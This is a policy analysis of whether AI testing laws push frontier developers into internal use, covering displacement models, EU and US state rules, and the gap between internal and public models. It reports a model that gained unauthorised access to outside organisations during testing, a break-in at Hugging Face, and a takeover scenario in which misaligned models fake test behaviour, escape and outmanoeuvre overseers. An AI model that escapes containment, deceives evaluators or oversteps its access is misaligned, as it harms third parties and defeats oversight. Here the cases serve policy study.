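In 1990, the criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease distinguished between benign and malign displacement. The break-even condition expresses this distinction numerically: displacement is benign when L × k is below 1 and malign when it is above 1. But the total doesn't show who bears the harm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing counts displacement as malign if it concentrates crime on fewer victims or moves it to more vulnerable people, and as benign if it does the reverse. CREST recommends comparing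 the harm a measure causes with the harm it prevents, but found that studies seldom report this.

L and k are also probably related, because the people most determined to continue may do the most damage. If 90 casual users of a model each cause one unit of harm and ten determined users each cause 81, the average is nine units per user. Suppose a ban stops all the casual users, while the determined ones move to another model and carry on as before. L is then only 0.1, but L alone overstates the ban's success because the users who moved each cause nine times the average harm before the ban. That makes k equal to 9 and L × k equal to 0.9, so the ban has stopped 90% of the activity but only 10% of the harm.

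### How far the comparison with crime holds

Crime studies average the choices of many offenders, none of whom matters much individually, so an average from a hundred burglary schemes does little to predict what one AI company will do. Frontier AI has few developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five with the most computing capacity. If one of them moved its riskiest work out of a rule's reach, that could matter more than anything the other four did.

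Companies have a sustained commercial motive, which makes them more like thieves than like people who get into fights. Their lawyers can also read a statute and find out exactly what it covers, whereas the Jersey City offenders misjudged where the police operation ended. Accidental diffusion of benefits is therefore probably less common in AI than in crime.

AI models can also be copied, which has no real equivalent in burglary. A burglar who moves to another street can still break into only one house at a time. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a developer who responds to a restriction by publishing them could supply thousands of users. L could then be far above 1, and the developer could not take the copies back.

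Crime figures also work as a measure of harm because crimes are frequent, but the worst harm from AI may come from one rare event. A channel with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and its record would then look the same as a safe channel's. Here k is a ratio between two small probabilities that nobody has measured, so even a precise estimate of L would not settle whether the rule had reduced the danger.

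These differences mostly suggest that crime research could understate the problem, but the physical requirements of frontier AI suggest it could overstate it. Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, scarce staff and enough customers to pay for both. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs, according to another Epoch AI estimate. A developer that wanted to leave a country would have to find a supplier elsewhere with enough chips. The destination may also have rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that since 2023 China has required security assessments before generative AI is deployed.

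However, scarcity is a weaker barrier than these figures suggest. Epoch AI also found that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so other developers have capacity to draw on. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability will fall about a thousandfold in five years, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies can afford to develop today may become much less expensive.

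Scarce chips do not stop a company from using a model internally instead of releasing it, because the company keeps the same chips and staff and gives up only the customers. Frontier developers are therefore hard to displace across borders but easy to displace into internal use, and a single leakage rate for "AI regulation" would hide this difference.

### Emissions that move

Climate policy is in some ways a better comparison than crime because, like AI oversight, it regulates companies. An emissions trading system caps the total emissions of the firms it covers and requires them to hold tradable permits. This raises their costs, so production and its emissions may shift to places without a cap. Economists call this shift carbon leakage and usually express it as L, the extra emissions elsewhere for each tonne cut under the cap.

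Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed both predictions and observed results. Across 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. The predicted rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions that a system covered. This fits the choice model, since wider coverage leaves firms fewer places to move to. But predicted leakage did not rise with the carbon price, although a higher price should give firms more reason to leave. Chen and colleagues call this puzzling, and suggest that features such as a country's energy efficiency may matter more than the price.

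The results depend on what researchers measured. When Chen and colleagues pooled studies of international trade in goods, they found no statistically significant effect. Studies of investment did find that firms set up new subsidiaries outside the regulated area. Many of the trade studies covered the early years of the EU system, when governments gave vulnerable industries free permits, so those firms had little reason to move. The difference between the trade and investment results may also be a reason to track where AI companies build their next data centres, since existing operations may stay put long after new investment starts going elsewhere.

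When only part of a company is regulated, the company can move a restricted activity to its unregulated parts or reduce it throughout. Chen and colleagues report that regulated firms in China's pilot systems shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies reduced emissions at both regulated and unregulated sites. Either could happen with an AI company's internal models.

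Estimates for manufacturing are lower. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, studied 14 sectors in 49 countries and found median leakage of about 3% but a mean of 14%. Severe leakage in some places and industries, especially small open economies and basic metals, raised the mean. A typical rate would therefore be a poor guide for an industry with only a few leading firms, which could be one of the extreme cases.

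Climate policy differs from AI oversight mainly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. In climate policy k is therefore 1, and a policy lowers global emissions as long as leakage is below 100%. With AI, 27% leakage would cancel the benefit if the uncovered activity were about 3.7 times as harmful.

Leakage can also occur even if no regulated firm moves. When regulated firms burn less coal, its price falls and firms elsewhere burn more. Similarly, if a restriction led a developer to rent fewer chips, the cloud company could rent the spare chips to a developer that the rule doesn't cover.

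### When a rule lowers safety without moving anything

A partial rule can backfire even if no one moves their activity elsewhere. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to safety, while each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

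Suppose each party receives 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Each then adds one unit, giving the product a safety level of 2 and each party a profit of 3. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the original developer, to bring the product's safety up to 1.8. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 1.8 units. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

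The rule backfired because it guaranteed a result that the developer previously had to help pay for. Laufer and colleagues found this effect across a wide range of settings, but also that suitable minimum standards for both parties avoid it and can leave both better off. The result is theoretical and applies to weak rules that cover only specialists, whereas laws aimed at frontier developers leave specialists out. Still, it means that a partial rule could do harm even if the leakage rate is zero.

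### Who is likely to move

For a frontier laboratory, the strictness of the rule matters most. Internal use is a poor substitute for sales, so a laboratory that can satisfy a testing law at modest cost will probably comply and release its model. If the law blocks the release or delays it for long, internal use becomes the best remaining option. Kwon and Casper propose that using a comparable system internally should trigger the same safety and security requirements as offering it to customers. In the choice model, a laboratory that switched to internal use would then still bear the cost of compliance, so it would have much less reason to switch.

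For a criminal, D may be negative, because moving to an open-weight model on a private computer keeps the activity out of the developer's logs, which reduces the risk of getting caught. A professional criminal therefore has good reason to switch, but an opportunist may lack the skill or hardware and may not care enough to acquire them.

The predictions below follow from the choice model and are not measurements.

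| Actor and restriction | Motive | Nearest uncovered option | Main obstacle to moving | Likelihood of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory facing a rule on release | Sustained | Internal use | Lost sales | Low if compliance is cheap, high if the rule blocks release; low across borders |
| Small developer facing a rule above a computing threshold | Sustained, but with little money | A model just below the threshold | Some loss of capability | High near the threshold, low far above it |
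| Paying customer who loses access to a model | Depends on the task | A rival or open-weight model | Lower quality and the work of switching | High for routine tasks, lower for tasks that need the best model |
| Criminal user who loses access to a model | Strong for professionals, weak for opportunists | An open-weight model on a private computer | Skill and hardware | High for professionals, low for opportunists |

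## Which laws cover models used only inside a company

A testing law gives a company a reason to keep a model internal only if the law treats internal use more lightly than release. Whether it does depends on the law's trigger, the event that starts the duty to test. In AI law, the trigger may be training a model with a certain amount of computing power, placing it on the market, putting it into service or using it internally. If the duty starts only on release, a company can avoid it by keeping the model internal, however dangerous the model is.

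Every frontier model has to be trained, so a law triggered by training covers internal models too, although it applies before anyone knows what the model can do. A company can avoid a law triggered by release by not releasing the model. A law triggered by internal use is harder to avoid, but internal use is hard to define because the engineers who rely on a new model for daily work are often still training and testing it.

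Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps. The rules often left unclear whether they applied to internal models. Companies assessed models on fixed dates, or when they judged that a model had changed enough to need it, while internal models change continuously. Regulators had no independent way to find out which internal models existed or what they could do. Since then, New York has finalised its law, the EU has gained the power to enforce its own, and Illinois has passed another.

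### Computing thresholds

A law's threshold determines which models it covers, and its trigger determines when its duties begin. California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, during training. The EU thresholds are lower. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives them as 10^23 for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with "high-impact" capabilities, which brings the strictest duties. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore face the strictest EU duties without counting as a frontier model in either state.

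California also counts later training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then refined with another 2 × 10^25 is over the threshold, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. But the definition does not mention the computing power used to train a teacher model, so a distilled student could apparently stay below the threshold while keeping much of its teacher's ability. The teacher itself would still be a frontier model.

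### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, so the law applies before the company releases anything. The company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, and giving the model to an outside tester does not count as a release.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must address the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper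 point out that the law never defines "extensively", so a company could argue that hundreds of engineers who use a model every day are still trying it out.

These large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute lets them do this quarterly or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, though Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the developer does not have to include the underlying test results.

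New York's law is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that large developers will send summaries of internal risk every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can share them with other agencies and write further reporting rules. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, and renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper think this partly closes the information gap, because the regulator will know which companies to ask, though not which models they run.

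California and New York can both fine a company for breaking its own framework, so enforcement reaches internal use, but the company writes the framework. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest laboratories. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

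The revenue threshold creates a less obvious gap. A start-up funded by investors has no revenue if it sells nothing, so it doesn't count as a large developer even if it trains a very large model. In California it would still have to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. But it would not have to send summaries of internal risk, and it would not face the law's civil fines, which apply only to large developers. An established laboratory couldn't exploit this gap by moving work to a subsidiary, because the threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

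Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents involving internal models, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count only if it caused death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

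Illinois has gone further on checking what companies report. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). An auditor could examine what a company would otherwise only summarise. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis of unreleased models, notes that development is one of the triggers in the Illinois law, but that the main disclosure duties in US state laws still depend on deployment.

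### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that this means first making it available for distribution or use, whether or not the provider charges for it. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. It is unclear whether a model that a company never sells can stay within these exclusions indefinitely.

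Kwon and Casper think a model that a company uses internally for real work counts as placed on the market under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use", so a company that gives its engineers a coding assistant built on its own model has arguably put a system into service. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider that puts into service a system containing its own model should be considered to have placed that model on the market.

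Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, makes the same argument and responds to an objection. The article that sets the Act's scope mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service, which could mean that the Act doesn't cover internal use. Apollo Research replies that Recital 97 applies because frontier companies use their models inside larger systems, with tools and permissions. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

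The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on a recital, which can guide how a court reads the Act's articles but can't create a duty by itself. The Commission's guidelines give the argument some support. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that maintains the code behind a public chatbot might well qualify, but it's less clear whether this covers a model that only runs experiments for its successor, which may be more dangerous.

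The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption does not cover AI that a company uses to speed up commercial model development, because the purpose is to create a product.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He also said it would be a stretch to treat a model's escape from a test as putting it into service. He disagrees with Kwon and Casper about testing, but they are mainly concerned with models already doing useful work, while he is concerned with models still in testing. The practical dispute is about when testing ends, which the company largely controls.

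The Commission has not settled whether the Act covers internal use. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers models that break out of their tests. In October an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny also relays this account.

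On the official's account, the Act would apply to an internal model once it escaped. A company could avoid this by containing its models properly, which a regulator would want anyway. But the Act would apply only after something had gone wrong, and the Commission would have to find out about it. A dangerous model that stayed contained would remain outside the Act for as long as the company was testing it.

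Even if the Act applies to an internal model, the regulator sees less than it would after a release. Besides assessing risk, signatories to the code of practice commit to reporting serious incidents, even for models they never release. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. But a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the model reaches the market. For a model that stays internal, the EU's AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

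EU penalties are much larger than those in the US states. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, and refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Next Web also lists restrictions on market access among the Commission's powers, but Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot impose them. Either way, the fine is the greater threat to a company that never planned to put its model on the market.

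### The planned investigations

The Commission may soon have to take a firmer position. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI Office's questions include whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

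Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies, so neither company yet faces a formal finding.

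Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That goes further than the official's account in October, because the breach would lie in what the company did before the model escaped. If the Commission adopted that view and the courts upheld it, keeping a model in testing would offer much less protection from the Act. A decision based only on the harm to Hugging Face would leave most of the exemption intact. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future ones, so even a decision against OpenAI might not settle later cases.

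### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to anyone developing advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper give a system trained with 10^26 operations as their example of what it would cover. The Department of Energy could request the developer's code, training data and weights, which is far more than California or New York will receive. But the department would first have to know which developers to ask, and a company that releases nothing gives it little reason to ask. Such a company also has little to fear from the bill's ban on deployment. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

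The White House has a voluntary alternative, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, companies have no legal trigger to avoid, but they can also ignore it without breaking the law. If the standards require companies to show auditors their internal models, the auditors could see models that a release-based law would miss.

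### Which rules reward keeping a model internal

A company that keeps a model internal can avoid the duties that apply only to released models. This gives companies a possible reason not to release a model, but it is not evidence that any company has kept one internal because of these rules.

| Rule | Threshold and main trigger | Duties for internal use | Who sees the results | Penalty | Reward for staying internal |
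|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties; placing on the market | Disputed; signatories assess risk and report serious incidents | AI Office | Up to 3% of global turnover | Potentially large, depending on the research exemption |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million revenue for most duties; training, deployment and extensive internal use | Risk framework, summaries and incident reports | Public for the framework; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Up to $1 million per violation | Small for large developers |
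| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds and similar triggers | Same, plus registration | Public for the framework; Department of Financial Services for the rest | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Small for large developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | About 10^26 operations; development, with enforcement at deployment | Code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy | Ban on deployment | Large |
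| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams, auditors and internal controls | Outside auditors | None in law | Unclear until the standards appear |

The federal bill would give companies the clearest incentive to keep models internal, because doing so would avoid the bill's main sanction. The incentive under EU law could be nearly as large if Scannell is right about testing, but much smaller if the Commission treats everyday internal use as placing a model on the market.

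In California and New York, a large developer that keeps a model internal avoids little more than the public transparency report. That report is a small burden, since both states accept a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. The duties on internal use are weak, but they apply whether or not the company releases the model.

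## The gap between internal and public models

If laws on release push AI work inside companies, the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one should grow. Anthropic's gap averaged about nine weeks of progress, at the current pace, between February and September 2026. But Anthropic chose its longest delay itself, and where a government held a model back, it used a request or an export control rather than a testing law.

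Some researchers think delaying releases is a mistake even if it doesn't push risky development into unmonitored channels. They think the most dangerous use of a model is building the next one, which happens inside the company, usually before anyone outside has seen the current model.

### The Mythos delay

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

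The public therefore waited 105 days longer than Anthropic's staff for a model of this class. Sources differ on whether Mythos itself has been released. *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* (Adorno, 2026) describes the later versions as one model sold in two forms, with Mythos having fewer safeguards and being available only to trusted partners. On that view, the public got a restricted form of Mythos in June. The AI Futures essay, written about four months after the first internal use, counts Mythos as still unreleased. An export control in June also led Anthropic to roll Fable back, so customers briefly lost access to it.

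### A gap of about five points

Jacob Brinton estimated the size of the gap in *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), using a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team from METR, which evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The chart shows scores for Anthropic's public models and several unreleased ones on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

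Epoch AI built the original index to compare models over long periods, since any single benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) eventually becomes too easy. The index gives each model one number for ability. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and fits all three so that they match the scores that models actually got:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

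A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The same gain in ability above that level can mean a slight improvement on one benchmark and a large one on another, depending on each benchmark's steepness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark's difficulty is 150 and a model's ability is 155. The model should score about 62% if the steepness is 0.1 and about 82% if it is 0.3.

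Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the internal and public data overlap very little, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

Brinton compared the best internal and best public scores for each day from late February, when most staff got access to an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when most staff got access to an unreleased model that METR calls Model 4. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable was unavailable.

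The five-point gap is easier to interpret as time. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reworked the same chart and put the recent trend at 29 points a year. At that pace, the gap equals about nine weeks of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. At the earlier pace, the same gap would have equaled four months of progress. Epoch AI's public index has risen by a similar 14 points a year since September 2024, although the two scales differ.

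The gap also varies over time. As dprkay points out, two of the internal models on the chart have the same date as a public model and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. Brinton's average is larger because it also includes the long periods when only staff had a new model.

The estimate is rough. METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the chart leaves out any earlier use by a small team, and the true gap may be longer. But Brinton's period begins on the day of an unusually large jump in ability, which probably makes the average higher than it would be over a longer period. dprkay also suggests that the apparent trend could be noise, because the chart's error bars are wide.

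The conversion into time is no more certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

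Brinton's figure also covers only one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's gap was typical. The assessment also ran only from 16 February to 16 March, ending less than three weeks after Mythos reached Anthropic's staff and before most of the delay that Brinton measured.

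### What employees say about unreleased models

Employees describe a larger gap than nine weeks would suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

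The sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But there is public evidence for some of what they described. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results.

These accounts don't necessarily contradict Brinton's estimate, which stops in September, because the employees were talking in November about newer models. Staff can also use a model much more heavily than customers do. Michael Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compares a laboratory's 36-hour research run, which used about 31 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), with the roughly 3 million a customer could get in that time from a fully used $200-a-month plan. Even if both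 had the same model, the laboratory would get more out of it, but a capability index would show no gap.

### Why companies hold models back

A company might keep a model internal because of a legal duty, a government request, its own caution, the cost of serving customers or a wish for secrecy. Faster progress can also widen the gap between internal and public models, even if the company behaves the same way. Several of these reasons may apply to the same model, but only a legal duty would support the claim that testing laws cause companies to keep models internal.

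Anthropic's caution is the best explanation for the Mythos delay. The AI Futures essay calls the delay voluntary, and the law gave Anthropic little reason to wait, since the transparency report California requires is only a small burden. A company could hold a model back to avoid provoking stricter laws, in which case its caution would come partly from the law, but showing that Anthropic did this would take evidence about its reasons.

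Governments were directly involved in two other episodes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a limited release after a request from the US government, and the June export control delayed Fable. Both restrictions widened the gap by holding back the public models. Either would count as displacement only if it also led the developer to do more work internally. The AI Futures essay suggests that the export control may have delayed internal use of Fable too, which would be the opposite of displacement.

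The essay also lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among measures that have delayed or could delay releases. It gives no example of any of the three delaying a release, and the New York law isn't yet in force.

Caution was again the stated reason in November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company attributed its decision to a statute, and these decisions may widen the gap more than any statute has.

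Ordinary business costs also discourage releases. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes that before a release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for jobs its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes staff and chips away from research. Patel expects the gap to grow by default, because these costs will rise while sales matter less to a company that believes it is close to building something far more valuable. Releases may also become unpopular if each new model threatens more jobs, whereas internal use attracts much less attention.

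Stix and colleagues had predicted that companies would hold back their best systems partly to reveal less to rivals. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions is consistent with this. It told METR they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions concern documents rather than models, but a company worried about what rivals could learn from a report has more reason to worry about what they could learn from the model itself.

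Faster progress widens the gap even if the delay before release stays the same. A 105-day delay produces a gap of about 4.3 points when models improve by 15 points a year, and 8.3 points when they improve by 29. If the pace doubled, a company that treated every model exactly as before would appear to be hiding twice as much. Attributing a growing gap to a law therefore requires measuring the gap in days as well as points.

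Internal use has meanwhile grown. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which put Anthropic's own use at roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. This is an investor's estimate, but if it's about right, the share rose mostly after Fable's release in June, when customers had a Mythos-class model for much of the time. If work had moved inside the company only because of the delay in public release, it should have grown most during the delay.

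The February timeline also counts against displacement. Staff started using Mythos at least five weeks before any partner did, and they would probably have done so even if Anthropic had planned to release it in March. The delay displaced work only to the extent that staff then used Mythos more than they would have if customers had been competing for the same chips. Nobody has published figures that show whether they did.

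### The case against delaying only release

The AI Futures essay describes the route to an AI takeover as a loop. A company uses a new model for AI research, and the model helps build a stronger successor. The company releases the successor, which then takes over if it wants to and can. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model.

On this account, a safety test at release could come too late, even though the takeover happens afterward. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it, which was already at work inside the company. A misaligned model, whose goals conflict with what people intended, could pass those goals on. A model serving a small group of people could likewise build a successor that serves them. The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, the project's fictional scenario, in which a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds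 a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A test in 2030, when its descendants kill off humanity, would come years too late.

The essay doubts that a company could keep such a model from the public for as long as it remained unsafe. A model that capable might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, or escape. Someone might steal its weights. Even if none of this happened, the model would be so useful that competition between companies or countries would create strong pressure to release it.

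Delay also has drawbacks. If the public only sees old models, voters and officials have less time to understand what is coming. Power becomes more concentrated, because only a few people can use the strongest models. Outsiders lose tools that could help them research safety or coordinate a response. The essay's author thinks giving access to selected researchers and officials recovers only some of the benefits of public release.

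METR's chart shows what the public can miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, and one jump no longer explains it. The difference is small given the margins of error, but it bears on whether AI research has begun to speed itself up.

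The argument applies even without displacement. Suppose a law delays a release by four months and internal use doesn't change. The leakage rate is then zero, and if we counted only the harm from each use, we would conclude that the law had helped. The AI Futures essay implies that the law might still have raised the risk, because the public use it prevented would have alerted people and spread power more widely.

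The argument depends on two other claims: that internal models contribute heavily to AI research, and that delaying a release doesn't slow that research much. The first has some support. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

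The second claim is less certain, because sales help pay for chips and a long enough delay could slow development, which the essay's author would welcome. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the author would go further and have companies release them before using them for that research.

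### Waiting periods

Several later proposals turn this into a rule. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow down, and its November sequel proposed principles for legislation. One principle is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

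Patel would amend the plan to start the waiting period at public release, so that no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The internal and public versions could differ, since Patel's example would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable was out. Brinton's simpler proposal would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Brinton doesn't think this would slow AI enough by itself, but expects it to cost companies little revenue and to preserve the American lead over China.

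Other proposals would delay internal use of a model without requiring its public release. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company file a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor and then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The post also cites an idea from the AI Futures Project that only models trained at least nine months earlier should assist AI research.

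The table applies each rule to Mythos. It assumes that Anthropic finished training on 24 February, would have released Fable on 9 June regardless, and never had to roll it back.

| Proposal | Wait before a model may help build its successor | Must it be public? | Earliest date for Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own experiment | 14 days | No | 10 March |
| annawang | 10 to 90 days after filing | No | 6 March to 25 May |
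| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | No | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton | Until release | Yes | 9 June |
| Patel | 90 days after release | Yes | 7 September |
| AI Futures Project | Nine months after training | No | 24 November |

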